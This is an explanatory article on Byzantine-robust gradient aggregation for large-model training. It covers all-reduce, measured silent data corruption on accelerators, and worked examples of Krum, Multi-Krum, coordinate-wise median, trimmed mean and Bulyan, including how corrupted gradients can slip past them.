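# Byzantine-robust distributed training when some accelerators return corrupted gradients

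## How a training cluster combines gradients, and what a corrupted one does

Byzantine-robust distributed training is the study of how to train one machine-learning model on many computers when some of them may return wrong results. Normally, each computer calculates a correction to the model, and the system averages the corrections. The best-known robust methods replace just the average with another statistic, such as a median, that a minority of bad values can shift by only a limited amount. Companies now train large language models on tens of thousands of accelerators (chips, such as GPUs and TPUs, that do the arithmetic), and they have almost no way to inspect the inside of the chips they buy.

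### Gradients, and why replicas average them

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, plus a fixed procedure that turns an input and those numbers into a prediction. A loss function scores how bad the predictions are on a batch of data. The gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly and all the others stayed the same. Its length is the number of parameters, which researchers call d. For the largest Llama 3 model, d is 405 billion (Meta, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

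One training step computes the gradient on a fresh batch and moves every parameter a little way downhill:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γ · gₜ

Here x is the list of parameters, g is the gradient, and γ is the learning rate, a small number. Meta's learning-rate schedule for Llama 3 405B covered 1.2 million of these steps, most of them on batches of 16 million tokens (word fragments).

One copy of the model would take too long to process that much text, so data parallelism uses several copies, or replicas, and gives each a different share of the batch. Each replica computes a gradient from its share, and the system averages these gradients before updating the parameters. If the shares are equal, the average is the gradient of the whole batch, apart from rounding. Honest replicas compute somewhat different gradients because they see different text. Averaging reduces this sampling noise, since the mean of n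 independent estimates has 1/√n of the spread of a single one. The noise is harmless in ordinary training, but it makes a wrong gradient much harder to recognise.

### All-reduce

The chips sum their gradients over the network with an operation called all-reduce. NVIDIA's *Collective Operations*, a documentation page for its communication library NCCL, defines all-reduce for k chips that each hold a list of N numbers. Afterwards, every chip holds the same list, in which each entry is the sum of the k original entries in that position. Dividing each entry by k gives the average.

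NCCL often arranges the chips in a ring to combine their gradients. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) gives an example with three GPUs, each of which splits its gradient into chunks a, b and c. GPU 0 sends a₀ to GPU 1, which adds a₁ and passes the sum to GPU 2, which adds a₂ to complete the total for that chunk. Chunk b starts at GPU 1 and ends at GPU 0, and chunk c starts at GPU 2 and ends at GPU 1, so every link is busy at once. On a second lap, the completed totals travel round the ring and each chip keeps a copy. *Demystifying NCCL* (2025) traces the same sequence in the library's code, where the repeated step on the first lap is to receive, add and send. Over both laps, each chip sends less than twice the data in its gradient, however many chips are in the ring.

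This efficiency has two drawbacks. After the first hop, each chip receives a partial sum, and nobody can recover the individual contributions from it. Each chip also does some of the adding for all the others.

Llama 3's training used a variant that pauses the operation halfway through. After the first lap, each chip holds the finished total for one slice of the gradient and uses it to update the matching slice of the parameters. The second lap then distributes the updated parameters instead of gradients. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes much the same arrangement at ByteDance, which trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs.

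### Splitting one replica over many chips

Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, says data parallelism takes almost no extra work because it needs no change to the model, and advises splitting the model itself only when it doesn't fit in one GPU's memory. Frontier models don't fit. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, not counting gradients or optimizer state, and each of the H100 GPUs that trained it has 80 gigabytes of memory.

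Tensor parallelism splits the matrices of a single layer across several chips. Each chip multiplies its own piece, and the chips must combine their partial results before the computation can continue. No two chips in the group compute the same piece, so there are no duplicate results to vote on.

Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips. Layer outputs, called activations, pass forward from chip to chip, and gradients pass back the other way. To keep all the chips busy, the system splits the batch into small pieces and feeds them through one after another.

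Meta stacked all three. For most of the training of Llama 3 405B the layout was

8 (tensor) × 16 (pipeline) × 128 (data) = 16,384 GPUs

The eight chips of each tensor-parallel group sat in one server. Sixteen such servers, each holding seven or eight of the model's 126 layers, made up one replica. Each replica therefore had 128 chips, and there happened to be 128 replicas as well. Each replica processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step.

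Chu, Xie and colleagues (2025) explain this nesting order in *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies*. Tensor parallelism communicates four times in every layer, and the chips have to wait for each exchange, so it uses the fast links inside a server. Data parallelism exchanges gradients and parameters only once per step and can overlap much of that traffic with computation, so it can use the slower links that span the whole cluster.

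The cluster computes the average in the textbook formula as 128 separate sums in parallel. Chips in the same position in each replica hold the same slice of the model, roughly 3 billion parameters, and each chip combines gradients only with its 127 counterparts in the other replicas.

The number of replicas can also change while the cluster stays the same size. Late in training, when Meta lengthened the input sequences to 131,072 tokens, it spread each sequence over 16 groups of GPUs. The same 16,384 GPUs then formed only 8 replicas of 2,048 GPUs each. Any method that compares replicas has far fewer to compare in that phase.

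Clusters have grown since then. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the communication software that Meta built for Llama 4, which supports jobs of more than 100,000 GPUs across several data-centre buildings. Tensor parallelism is still innermost in this setup, and data parallelism is outermost.

### What one bad gradient can do

Call whatever submits one gradient for averaging a worker. In the early papers a worker is a single machine; in a cluster like Meta's it is a whole replica. Suppose there are n workers, and all but the last are honest. Pick any target u, as large as you like and pointing in any direction. The last worker sends

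gₙ = n·u − (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ₋₁)

If one of n workers sends n·u minus the sum of the honest gradients, where u is any vector, the honest gradients cancel in the sum and the average is exactly u. For example, with 128 workers, if the 127 honest ones each send 0.01 for some parameter, a single worker that sends −129.27 changes the average to −1.

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved this for every weighted sum whose weights are all non-zero, so giving some workers less weight does not help. Setting the bad worker's weight to zero would help, but that requires knowing which worker is bad.

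The formula requires the bad worker to have the sum of everyone else's gradients, which is routine in a ring all-reduce. The chip that makes the last addition for a chunk has just received the sum of all the other contributions to that chunk, and it can send on any total.

A corrupted gradient can do this damage without anyone intending it. Llama 3's training run summed gradients across replicas in a 32-bit number format. In that format, flipping the top bit of the exponent turns 0.01 into about 3 × 10³⁶, and averaging over 128 replicas still leaves more than 10³⁴. Operators can catch an error that large with a simple limit on gradient size, but the limit might not catch the much smaller −129.27.

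Real training runs pass the averaged gradient through an optimizer, which limits the damage somewhat. Llama 3 used AdamW, which rescales each entry by a running record of its recent size, so one absurd gradient cannot move the parameters arbitrarily far in a single step. It can still send the step in the wrong direction, and the inflated record then shrinks later steps even when their gradients are correct. If the corruption continues, AdamW offers no protection, because it receives only the averaged gradient.

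All-reduce then sends the result to every worker. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* that a corrupted gradient from one node can contaminate the update on every worker, and that the summing hides where the fault began. The replicas remain identical, with the same errors in each.

### Byzantine faults

In a Byzantine fault, a broken component keeps returning output instead of stopping, as engineers often assume it will, and that output may be anything at all. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes several generals who surround a city and communicate only by messenger. The loyal generals have to agree on a common plan, and a small number of traitors, who "may do anything they wish", must not be able to lead them to adopt a bad one.

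The original problem is hard largely because traitors can tell different generals different things. Lamport and colleagues showed that with ordinary unsigned messages, the loyal generals can succeed only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total. The machine-learning version mostly avoids this difficulty. Blanchard and colleagues assume a trustworthy central server that receives one gradient from each of n workers, up to f of them Byzantine, and combines the gradients by some formula. The remaining problem is choosing the formula. A ring of chips has no such server, so using the resulting rules in a real cluster requires adding something that does the server's job.

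The classical way to handle unreliable hardware is to have several processors compute the same thing and take a majority vote. As Lamport and colleagues note, this is based on the assumption that all the healthy processors produce the same output. Replicas in data-parallel training produce different gradients because each works on different text. Giving them all the same text would make them repeat one another's work, and the cluster would lose the speed that replicas are meant to provide. A robust aggregation rule therefore has to find roughly where the uncorrupted gradients lie, even though no two of them are the same.

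Blanchard and colleagues assume a worst case in which the Byzantine workers can see every honest gradient, know the server's formula, and act together. No ordinary defect behaves like that. The best argument for planning for it with accelerators is that a buyer cannot list all the ways a modern GPU might go wrong, or rule out tampering, because the chip has tens of billions of transistors and its design is a trade secret. A guarantee that holds for any behaviour does not depend on such a list. It also covers mixed causes. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), the conference version of the paper, names software bugs, network delays and skewed local data alongside deliberate attackers.

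Lamport and colleagues concluded that tolerating arbitrary faults is inherently resource-intensive, and that the only way to use fewer resources is to assume something about the kind of fault. The model makes no assumptions about how the bad workers behave, but it does make the strong assumption that there are at most f of them.

### Defects, a few trojans, and a trojan in every chip

Whether that limit is plausible depends on where the corruption comes from. There are three situations to distinguish, because a defence against one may be useless against another.

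In the mildest case, a few chips have accidental defects. A marginal circuit occasionally gets a result wrong without signalling an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta attributed 6 of the 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training to it. Nobody chooses the wrong values, and there is no reason to expect errors from separate chips to match. The Byzantine model is therefore more pessimistic than necessary here, and defences that assume something about the faults and need less computation may well be enough.

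A few chips might instead carry a hardware trojan, a malicious change to the circuits that usually stays inactive until something triggers it. For example, someone might slip altered chips into part of a shipment. The Byzantine model best describes this case, in which the bad chips are still few but an attacker designs their errors. The attacker can keep the errors small enough to pass for sampling noise, make them coincide across chips, and prevent them from appearing during acceptance tests.

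The last possibility is that the attacker altered the design or the manufacturing process instead of individual parts, putting a trojan in every chip of one make. If all of a cluster's accelerators are of that make and the trigger reaches them together, there are no honest workers (f equals n), and no theorem that assumes an honest majority applies.

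## What faulty accelerators have been measured to do to training

Cloud companies keep finding defective accelerators in their own fleets and can run training jobs on them, which provides direct evidence of how accidental defects affect training. The errors are far milder than the worst case that robust aggregation rules are designed to handle. They usually change a gradient by a few per cent or less and do little harm to most training runs. They do damage a few runs, often with no warning in the loss curve.

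### Training on fifteen faulty nodes

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) paired each of 15 faulty nodes (servers with several accelerators) with a healthy one and trained the same model on the same data on both. The faulty nodes came from a cloud provider's fleet and had failed stress tests because of silent data corruption. Some had initially passed those tests and became faulty only after use in training. A compiler fixed the order of all the arithmetic, so healthy nodes produced bit-identical results and any difference within a pair had to come from the defect.

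After the first wrong update, the two partners are training different models, and their gradients would differ even if the hardware made no more errors. Ma and colleagues therefore ran three versions of the experiment. In the first, the healthy node overwrote the faulty node's results after every attention and feed-forward block (the two halves of a transformer layer). In the second, it overwrote only the parameters, after each optimizer step. In the third, the faulty nodes ran uncorrected.

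Twelve of the 15 faulty nodes made errors in the first version, at very different rates. On Node 11, 2.9% of the values output by the forward attention computation were wrong. Node 15 made errors in only one type of computation, where about one value in a hundred trillion was wrong. The errors tended to come in bursts. At the worst moments on several nodes, the wrong values were off by an average of more than 100 times the size of the correct value.

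Little of this reached the gradient. In the second version, Ma and colleagues measured

‖g′ − g‖ / ‖g‖

at every step, where g is the healthy node's gradient, g′ is the faulty node's, and the bars denote length (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). The highest value on any node was 0.051, on Node 11. For the median node, the highest value was 0.008.

The error frequencies from the first version are probably too low, because the copying leaves the chips less busy, and less busy chips seem to err less often. Node 14 rarely made an error in the first version, but its gradient was wrong at every step in the second.

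In the third version, the faulty nodes had nearly the same loss curves as the healthy node, but their parameters drifted steadily away from its parameters. Most nodes drifted at similar speeds however often they erred, so a small error seems to be enough to lead training to different parameters, which may be just as good. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an already trained model, on sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the models from faulty nodes scored about as well as the one from healthy hardware, and their answers differed from that model's no more than those of a model that had seen the same data in a different order.

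One model was a total loss. The table compares some of the nodes on CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension test.

| Node | Wrong values in forward attention | Highest gradient error | CosmosQA accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | none | 0 | 90.8% |
| 11 | 2.9% | 0.051 | 90.6% |
| 10 | 0.48% | 0.010 | 90.0% |
| 4 | 4 in a billion | 0.019 | 90.3% |
| 6 | 2 in a billion | 0.004 | 0.0% |

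Node 6 had one of the lower error rates, and its other fine-tuned models were normal, but on this task its loss spiked too near the end of the run for the model to recover. Node 4's loss also spiked, but earlier, and its model recovered. The timing of the spike seems to have mattered more than the node's error rate. Ma and colleagues saw no spikes in pre-training, but they warn that their runs may have been too short or their models too small to produce any.

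### Defects that come and go

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's production clusters. Pre-deployment tests caught only a quarter of the defects. Another quarter appeared within two months of deployment, 10% within six months, and the remaining 40% at around a year. Once a GPU began producing errors, it usually got worse. The vendor's analysis suggests the cause is wear, with heavy use gradually changing the circuits' electrical resistance.

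Whether a defective GPU gives wrong results also depends on what it is computing. One of the GPUs got 32-bit matrix multiplications wrong only when the inputs fell within certain ranges, and its errors were smaller than 0.001. Another got them wrong across the whole range tested. Zheng and colleagues tried different number formats on four GPUs that had failed at matrix multiplication, and all four gave correct results in both 16-bit formats. Temperatures, clock speeds and memory-error counts looked normal on the defective GPUs.

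Zheng and colleagues measured how often the errors recurred by replaying the exact workload that had triggered the alert on each GPU. The share of replays that produced errors ranged from one in a hundred million to 100%. This helps explain why standard stress tests, which repeat synthetic calculations, missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs at ByteDance.

Faulty accelerators also affect training unpredictably. Engineers at ByteDance started ten runs from one checkpoint (a saved state of the model) on the same cluster. At least six had loss spikes, and the spikes did not all come at the same step. In other cases the corruption crashed the program at a correct line of code, and engineers often spent days or weeks looking for a software bug.

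A worker with a defective chip therefore returns correct gradients at most steps. A robust aggregation rule that evaluates workers anew at each step can handle this, but a permanent list of bad workers works only if someone detects the fault while it is occurring.

### Which errors fade and which do lasting damage

Nobody can choose where a real defect strikes, so researchers inject artificial errors to find out which ones matter.

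Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated a data-centre GPU down to its logic gates, with one point in the circuit stuck at 0 or 1. Of about 600 million corrupted output values, 51% had turned into zero, 48% into another finite number, and 1% into infinity or NaN ("not a number", the code for an undefined result). Many operators check for NaN and infinity, but that check alone would miss nearly all of these errors where they arise. The share of zeros may be partly an artefact, because the output memory started out filled with zeros and a fault that stopped the chip from writing a result left a zero behind. In a real training run, such a fault might leave an old value instead.

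Tung and colleagues also found that faults flipped exponent bits, which set a number's order of magnitude, less often than other bits. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped individual bits in the inputs of matrix multiplications while training small Llama-style models on a single GPU. Only flips in the exponent measurably raised the loss. Together, the two results partly explain why most corruption has so little effect.

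The damage also depends heavily on how often errors occur. Altenbernd and colleagues injected errors into one sensitive computation at different rates and compared the loss after 1,000 steps, which was 4.30 without faults:

| Steps with a fault | Loss after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Every step | 7.38 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |

Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, found much the same in 7,664 training runs of two GPT-2 models. Each run had one simulated faulty GPU out of 16, with error patterns taken from a simulation of the H100's circuit design. Faults in up to 1% of steps made no detectable difference to perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. At higher rates, the typical run was still close to normal, but the worst runs had far higher perplexity. With a fault at every step in one 16-bit format, the median perplexity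 was 28.58, against 28.54 without faults, while the worst 5% of runs ended above 192.

Errors can also slow training without ruining the model. In longer runs, Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults about once every 100 steps into the two computations where faults did the most harm. After 10,000 steps, the loss was 3,000 to 4,000 steps behind that of a healthy run, so each fault had set training back by 30 to 40 steps on average. They describe these fault rates as a stress test, well above anything operators have reported.

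Training software usually scales down any gradient whose length exceeds a threshold. If one entry is infinite, the length is infinite too, and the scaling factor becomes zero. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that in this way one bad replica could wipe out a whole cluster's work for that step. The optimizer would then move the parameters using only the momentum accumulated from earlier gradients.

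The studies disagree about which part of the computation is most fragile. Altenbernd and colleagues found the forward pass robust and the backward pass, which computes the gradients, sensitive. Tyagi and colleagues found that errors did serious damage in the forward pass and in the gradients that layers pass back to one another, but that training mostly recovered from errors in the weight gradients. They credit this recovery partly to averaging, which divides one GPU's error by the number of GPUs. But averaging also dilutes errors that reach a replica's gradient by any other route, so it can't be the whole explanation. A more likely reason is that an error in a weight gradient stays in one matrix, while an error in a layer's output spreads through the rest of the network. The experiments also differed in setup. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped single bits on one GPU, with no averaging, while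 Tyagi and colleagues corrupted whole patches of values. Their models had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and it is unclear which pattern would hold at 405 billion.

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured both immediate and lasting damage from corrupting 100,000 values at a time, in 1% of steps, on one worker. Errors in the output of a feed-forward block made the loss jump, but the effect faded. Errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine how much weight the model gives each word when processing another, barely changed the loss at first but left some of the largest gaps at the end. The attention mechanism converts its scores into proportions between 0 and 1, so even a very wrong score produces an output of normal size. The model still gives too much weight to the wrong words, and later updates build on that mistake.

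This is one reason loss curves hide corruption. Another is that the loss is not very sensitive to it. When Zheng and colleagues altered a tenth of the values in a training run by 1% or 10%, the loss initially changed by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training went on. In some of the runs by Tyagi and colleagues, the loss curve looked normal throughout, but the parameters drifted steadily away from those of fault-free training, and the resulting models did worse on two language tests. Drift can therefore be more harmful than it looked in the fine-tuning experiments of Ma and colleagues.

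### How often it happens

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng et al., 2026) reports the best count. AEGIS, a system that checks for corruption during training at ByteDance, found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours. Only three of the 18 had shown up as training failures. Other checks found just one more faulty GPU. Every incident could be reproduced on the same GPU, at intervals ranging from seconds to days, so these were lasting defects and not one-off events such as cosmic-ray strikes.

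That is one faulty GPU per 2.7 million GPU-hours. A cluster of 16,384 GPUs runs for 2.75 million GPU-hours a week, so it would have roughly one newly faulty GPU each week. A cluster of 100,000 would have nearly one a day. The long-run rate may be somewhat lower, because 13 of the 18 incidents came in the first half of the period, and some of those GPUs had probably been faulty from the start. At the second-half rate, a 16,384-GPU cluster would have one incident every nine days.

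Meta's six interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training also come to one every nine days, and Ma and colleagues cite a Google estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini. These rates are surprisingly close given that they measure different things. Meta counted corruption that interrupted the job, while most of the corruption AEGIS found had caused no visible failure, so Meta's true rate was probably higher.

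If operators remove faulty GPUs promptly, a cluster of this size will rarely have more than one or two at once. If they never removed any, a 13-week run would end with about 13 faulty GPUs, which could affect up to 13 of Llama 3's 128 replicas, still a small minority.

### Hardware errors and sampling noise

A robust aggregation rule can recognise a faulty replica only if the error stands out from sampling noise. A quantity called the gradient noise scale makes it possible to estimate that noise:

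B = tr(Σ) / ‖G‖²

Here G is the true gradient, averaged over all the data, and tr(Σ) is the total variance of a single token's gradient. If a replica processes b tokens per step, the noise in its gradient is √(B/b) times as long as G.

*OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the gradient noise scale, B, by comparing the gradients of individual GPUs with their average. In well-tuned language-model runs with up to a billion parameters, B ended up between 500,000 and a million tokens. Each Llama 3 replica processed about 131,000 tokens per step for most of the run. If B was similar for Llama 3, the noise in one replica's gradient was two to three times as long as the true gradient.

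Ma and colleagues measured the 0.051 relative to a gradient that already contains sampling noise. That noise would make up √(B/(B + b)), or about 0.9, of the length of a replica's gradient, which is around 18 times the worst hardware error on any of the 15 nodes and more than 100 times the error on the median node. Averaging over 128 replicas would shrink even the worst error to about a thousandth of the length of the true gradient.

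The margin between gradient noise and hardware error could be much narrower. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reports noise scales for two models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, that are several orders of magnitude below 17 million tokens, the largest batch that did not hurt training. If "several" means three, the noise would be about a third of a replica's gradient, or more than six times the worst hardware error. If it means four, the noise would be only about twice the worst hardware error.

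Comparing lengths also doesn't show whether errors accumulate or how they are spread across the gradient. Sampling noise differs at every step and largely cancels over time, but a defect may repeatedly push the parameters in the same direction. A hardware error that is small overall may also be concentrated in a few entries of the gradient, where it would stand out. Even so, most accidental corruption is probably too small to detect by comparing replicas, and usually too small to do much harm. A robust rule would help mainly at the rare step where a defect produces a huge or infinite gradient, and checking the length of each replica's gradient before averaging would catch many of those with less computation.

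## How Krum, trimmed mean and coordinate-wise median work

A small example shows how the main robust aggregation rules differ. Seven workers report these values for one parameter:

0.7, 0.95, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 10, 10

The first five values are honest and the two 10s are corrupted, so n is 7 and f is 2. The honest values average 1.01, but the average of all seven is 3.58, well above any honest value.

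### Krum

A simple rule is to return the gradient with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues explain why this fails against two corrupted workers who cooperate. The average of a set of points has the smallest sum of squared distances to them. One corrupted worker can therefore send a huge value, which moves the average far from the honest gradients, while the other sends that average. In the example, they could send 100 and 17.51. The average of the seven values is then 17.51, so the server picks it.

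Another idea is to look at every group of n − f gradients and trust the most tightly packed one. This is more robust, but the number of groups grows very quickly. Seven workers with f = 2 form 21 groups, and 128 workers with f = 13 form about 2 × 10¹⁷.

Krum combines the two ideas. (Blanchard and colleagues named it after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire.) It measures how close each gradient is to the others, but counts only the nearest ones:

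1. Compute the squared distance between every pair of gradients.
2. Give each gradient gᵢ a score, s(i) = Σ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖², where the sum runs over the n − f − 2 gradients closest to gᵢ.
3. Return the gradient with the lowest score. If two are tied, take the one from the worker with the lower number.

In the example, each value has three neighbours:

| Value | Three nearest values | Score |
|---|---|---|
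| 0.7 | 0.95, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.3125 |
| 0.95 | 1.0, 1.1, 0.7 | 0.0875 |
| 1.0 | 0.95, 1.1, and 0.7 or 1.3 | 0.1025 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 0.95, 1.3 | 0.0725 |
| 1.3 | 1.1, 1.0, 0.95 | 0.2525 |
| 10 (both) | 10, 1.3, 1.1 | 154.9 |

Krum returns 1.1. It scores each value by its distances to its three nearest neighbours. The two 10s are identical, so the distance between them is zero, but the other two neighbours of each are honest values far from 10.

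Counting only the n − f − 2 nearest neighbours leaves each gradient with f + 1 non-neighbours. At most f of these can be corrupted, so an honest gradient has at least one honest non-neighbour. Any corrupted gradient among its neighbours must be at least as close to it as that honest non-neighbour. Corrupted workers therefore cannot raise the scores of honest gradients much, and Krum can select a corrupted gradient only if it is fairly close to some honest ones.

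Krum needs n ≥ 2f + 3. Suppose f = 2 and there were five workers, with values 0.95, 1.0, 1.1, 10 and 10. Krum would score each value using only its nearest neighbour, so the two 10s would both score zero and Krum would return 10.

Researchers count neighbours in different ways. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) uses the n − f closest points including the gradient itself, one more neighbour than the 2017 formula. In the seven-worker example, this changes the selected gradient from 1.1 to 1.0. Both values are reasonable, but two programs that claim to implement Krum may return different gradients.

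### Who chooses f

Krum cannot infer f from the gradients, so someone has to set it. *Fast and Secure Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2019) describes f as a contract between the system's designer and its user, under which the system is protected only up to the agreed number. The paper suggests basing f on failure rates. If about 1% of the machines in a data centre fail each day, f could be 1% of n. The Multi-Krum implementation in Flower, a library for training models across many devices, also takes the number of malicious nodes as a setting (*Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum*).

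Choosing f is fairly easy for accidental defects. In a cluster the size of Llama 3's, f = 2 would usually be enough if operators removed faulty chips promptly. Deliberately altered chips have no such failure rate, so an operator worried about them might choose the largest f that the rule allows, but with most rules a larger f means using less of the honest workers' data.

### Multi-Krum

Krum returns one worker's gradient and discards the rest, including the honest ones. Multi-Krum averages the m gradients with the lowest scores. With m = 3 in the example, it averages 1.1, 0.95 and 1.0 to get 1.02. With m = 5, it averages all the honest values and gets 1.01, the desired result.

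Blanchard and colleagues originally proposed a slower method, which selected one gradient with Krum, removed it, and ran Krum again on the rest until it had m gradients. This multiplies the computation by m, and each removal leaves fewer workers for the next round. With f = 2, Krum needs at least seven workers, so a group of seven could not run a second round. They suggested taking the m best scores from a single round instead, but left open whether that was safe.

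*AGGREGATHOR* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2019), which describes a system that added robust rules to Google's TensorFlow, includes a proof that training with the single-round version still converges for any m up to n − f − 2. Bareilles and colleagues (2026) call their proof the first that Multi-Krum is robust. Instead of convergence, they prove a limit on how far the result can be from the honest average, and they allow m up to n − f. They also list many papers in which researchers prefer Multi-Krum to Krum, often because it trains faster.

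### Coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean

Krum either uses or discards each gradient as a whole. The other main approach handles each entry of the gradient separately. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) studied two rules of this kind, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean.

The coordinate-wise median handles each of the d entries separately, sorting the n values the workers sent and returning the middle one. In the example, the median of the seven values is 1.1. The rule doesn't require choosing f and needs only n ≥ 2f + 1, which is the best possible condition because no rule works once half the workers are corrupted.

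The trimmed mean also sorts the values for each entry, but it discards the f highest and the f lowest and averages the rest:

result = (sum of the n − 2f middle values) / (n − 2f)

In the example, the trimmed mean discards 0.7, 0.95 and both 10s, and averages 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 to get 1.13. Yin and colleagues define β as the fraction of workers trimmed at each end, which here is 2/7. If β is too low, corrupted values stay in the average. Trimming only one value at each end would leave one of the 10s and give 2.87.

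If a corrupted value survives the trimming, at most f - 1 of the f values that the server cut from the top can be corrupted. At least one of them is therefore honest, and it is at least as high as the survivor. The same is true at the bottom, so every value that the server averages lies between the lowest and highest honest values. The median is a trimmed mean with as much trimming as possible, so the same argument applies to it.

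The two corrupted 10s still move the median up one place from 1.0, the median of the honest values alone. More corrupted workers would move it further. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) shows that when corrupted workers are only just a minority, they can push the median to the most extreme honest value.

### A result that no worker sent

Suppose the seven workers now report two entries each. The honest gradients are (0.7, 1.2), (0.95, 0.9), (1.0, 1.3), (1.1, 0.8) and (1.3, 1.0), and both corrupted workers send (10, −10). The rules return:

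| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of the honest gradients | (1.01, 1.04) |
| Average of all seven | (3.58, −2.11) |
| Coordinate-wise median | (1.1, 0.9) |
| Trimmed mean | (1.13, 0.9) |
| Krum | (0.95, 0.9) |

The coordinate-wise median, (1.1, 0.9), takes its first entry from one worker and its second from another, and no worker sent that vector. Krum instead returns a gradient that one worker computed from a batch of text.

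The coordinate-wise median can lose information even when every worker is honest. Suppose three workers send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their average is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), but their coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0) because two of the three values in each coordinate are zero. The model therefore doesn't change, even though every worker sent a nonzero gradient.

### How one large error can get past Krum

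Krum compares gradients only by their total distance across all entries, so it can miss a very large error in one entry.

Suppose the gradient has 10,000 entries, and the honest values for each entry have a standard deviation of 0.2, about as in the example. The squared distance between two honest gradients is then about

2 × 0.2² × 10,000 = 800

Both corrupted workers now send the average of the five honest gradients, except in the first entry, where they send 10. The average lies in the middle of the honest gradients, so its squared distance from each is only about 320. The false entry adds about 80, bringing the squared distance to about 400. Each corrupted gradient's neighbours are the other corrupted gradient and two honest ones, so it scores about 0 + 400 + 400 = 800. An honest gradient's neighbours are the two corrupted gradients and one honest one, so it scores about 400 + 400 + 800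 = 1,600.

Krum therefore picks a corrupted gradient, and the first entry of the result is 10. Multi-Krum with m = 3 would average the two corrupted gradients with an honest one and return about 7 for that entry. The coordinate-wise median would still return 1.1.

In this example, the error in the first entry could reach almost 30 before Krum chose an honest gradient instead. This limit grows in proportion to √d because noise in the other entries increases the distances between honest gradients, which allows a larger error in a single entry. For Llama 3 405B, √d is about 640,000, so the error in a corrupted entry could be hundreds of thousands of times the normal noise.

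*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) drew attention to this problem and argued that a proof of convergence is not enough, because training a large neural network can settle in many places, some much worse than others. Damaskinos and colleagues call a rule weakly resilient if training still settles where the gradient is close to zero. For strong resilience, every entry of the rule's output must also be within about 1/√d of the same entry in some honest gradient. Krum and Multi-Krum are only weakly resilient.

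El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui think weak resilience may be enough in practice against an attacker with no more computing power than the server. They estimate that finding the most harmful gradient the rule would still accept takes about 10²⁰ operations per step with 100 workers and a billion parameters. However, the corrupted workers above needed only the honest average, which takes about as much arithmetic as ordinary averaging.

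### Bulyan

Bulyan, the remedy proposed in *The Hidden Vulnerability*, uses both approaches. It first selects a set of gradients with a rule such as Krum, and then checks the selected gradients entry by entry. In the version that El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui describe, the steps are:

1. Use Multi-Krum to select m gradients.
2. For each entry, find the median of the m selected values.
3. Average the m − 2f values closest to that median.

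The first step removes gradients whose overall distance from the others is large. The second and third steps catch a large error in a single entry of a gradient that passed the first.

Bulyan needs more workers, n ≥ 4f + 3, because it discards values in both stages and must have enough honest ones left at the end. Seven workers are enough only for f = 1, so the example needs one of its 10s replaced with an honest value of 1.05. With m = 4, Multi-Krum might select the remaining corrupted gradient along with honest ones whose first entries are 0.95, 1.0 and 1.1. The median of these four entries is 1.05. Bulyan then averages the two values closest to the median, 1.0 and 1.1, which gives 1.05 and leaves out the 10.

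The extra workers matter more when a cluster has few replicas. With the 128 replicas of Llama 3's main training phase, the median and trimmed mean could tolerate 63 corrupted ones, Krum 62 and Bulyan 31. With the 8 replicas of its long-sequence phase, the median and trimmed mean could tolerate 3, Krum 2 and Bulyan 1.

### Small errors in every entry

The coordinate-wise rules keep each entry within the honest range, but small errors in many entries can add up. The corrupted workers in the example moved the median by 0.1. If they did the same in all 10,000 entries, no single entry would look unusual, but the error vector would have a length of 0.1 × √10,000 = 10.

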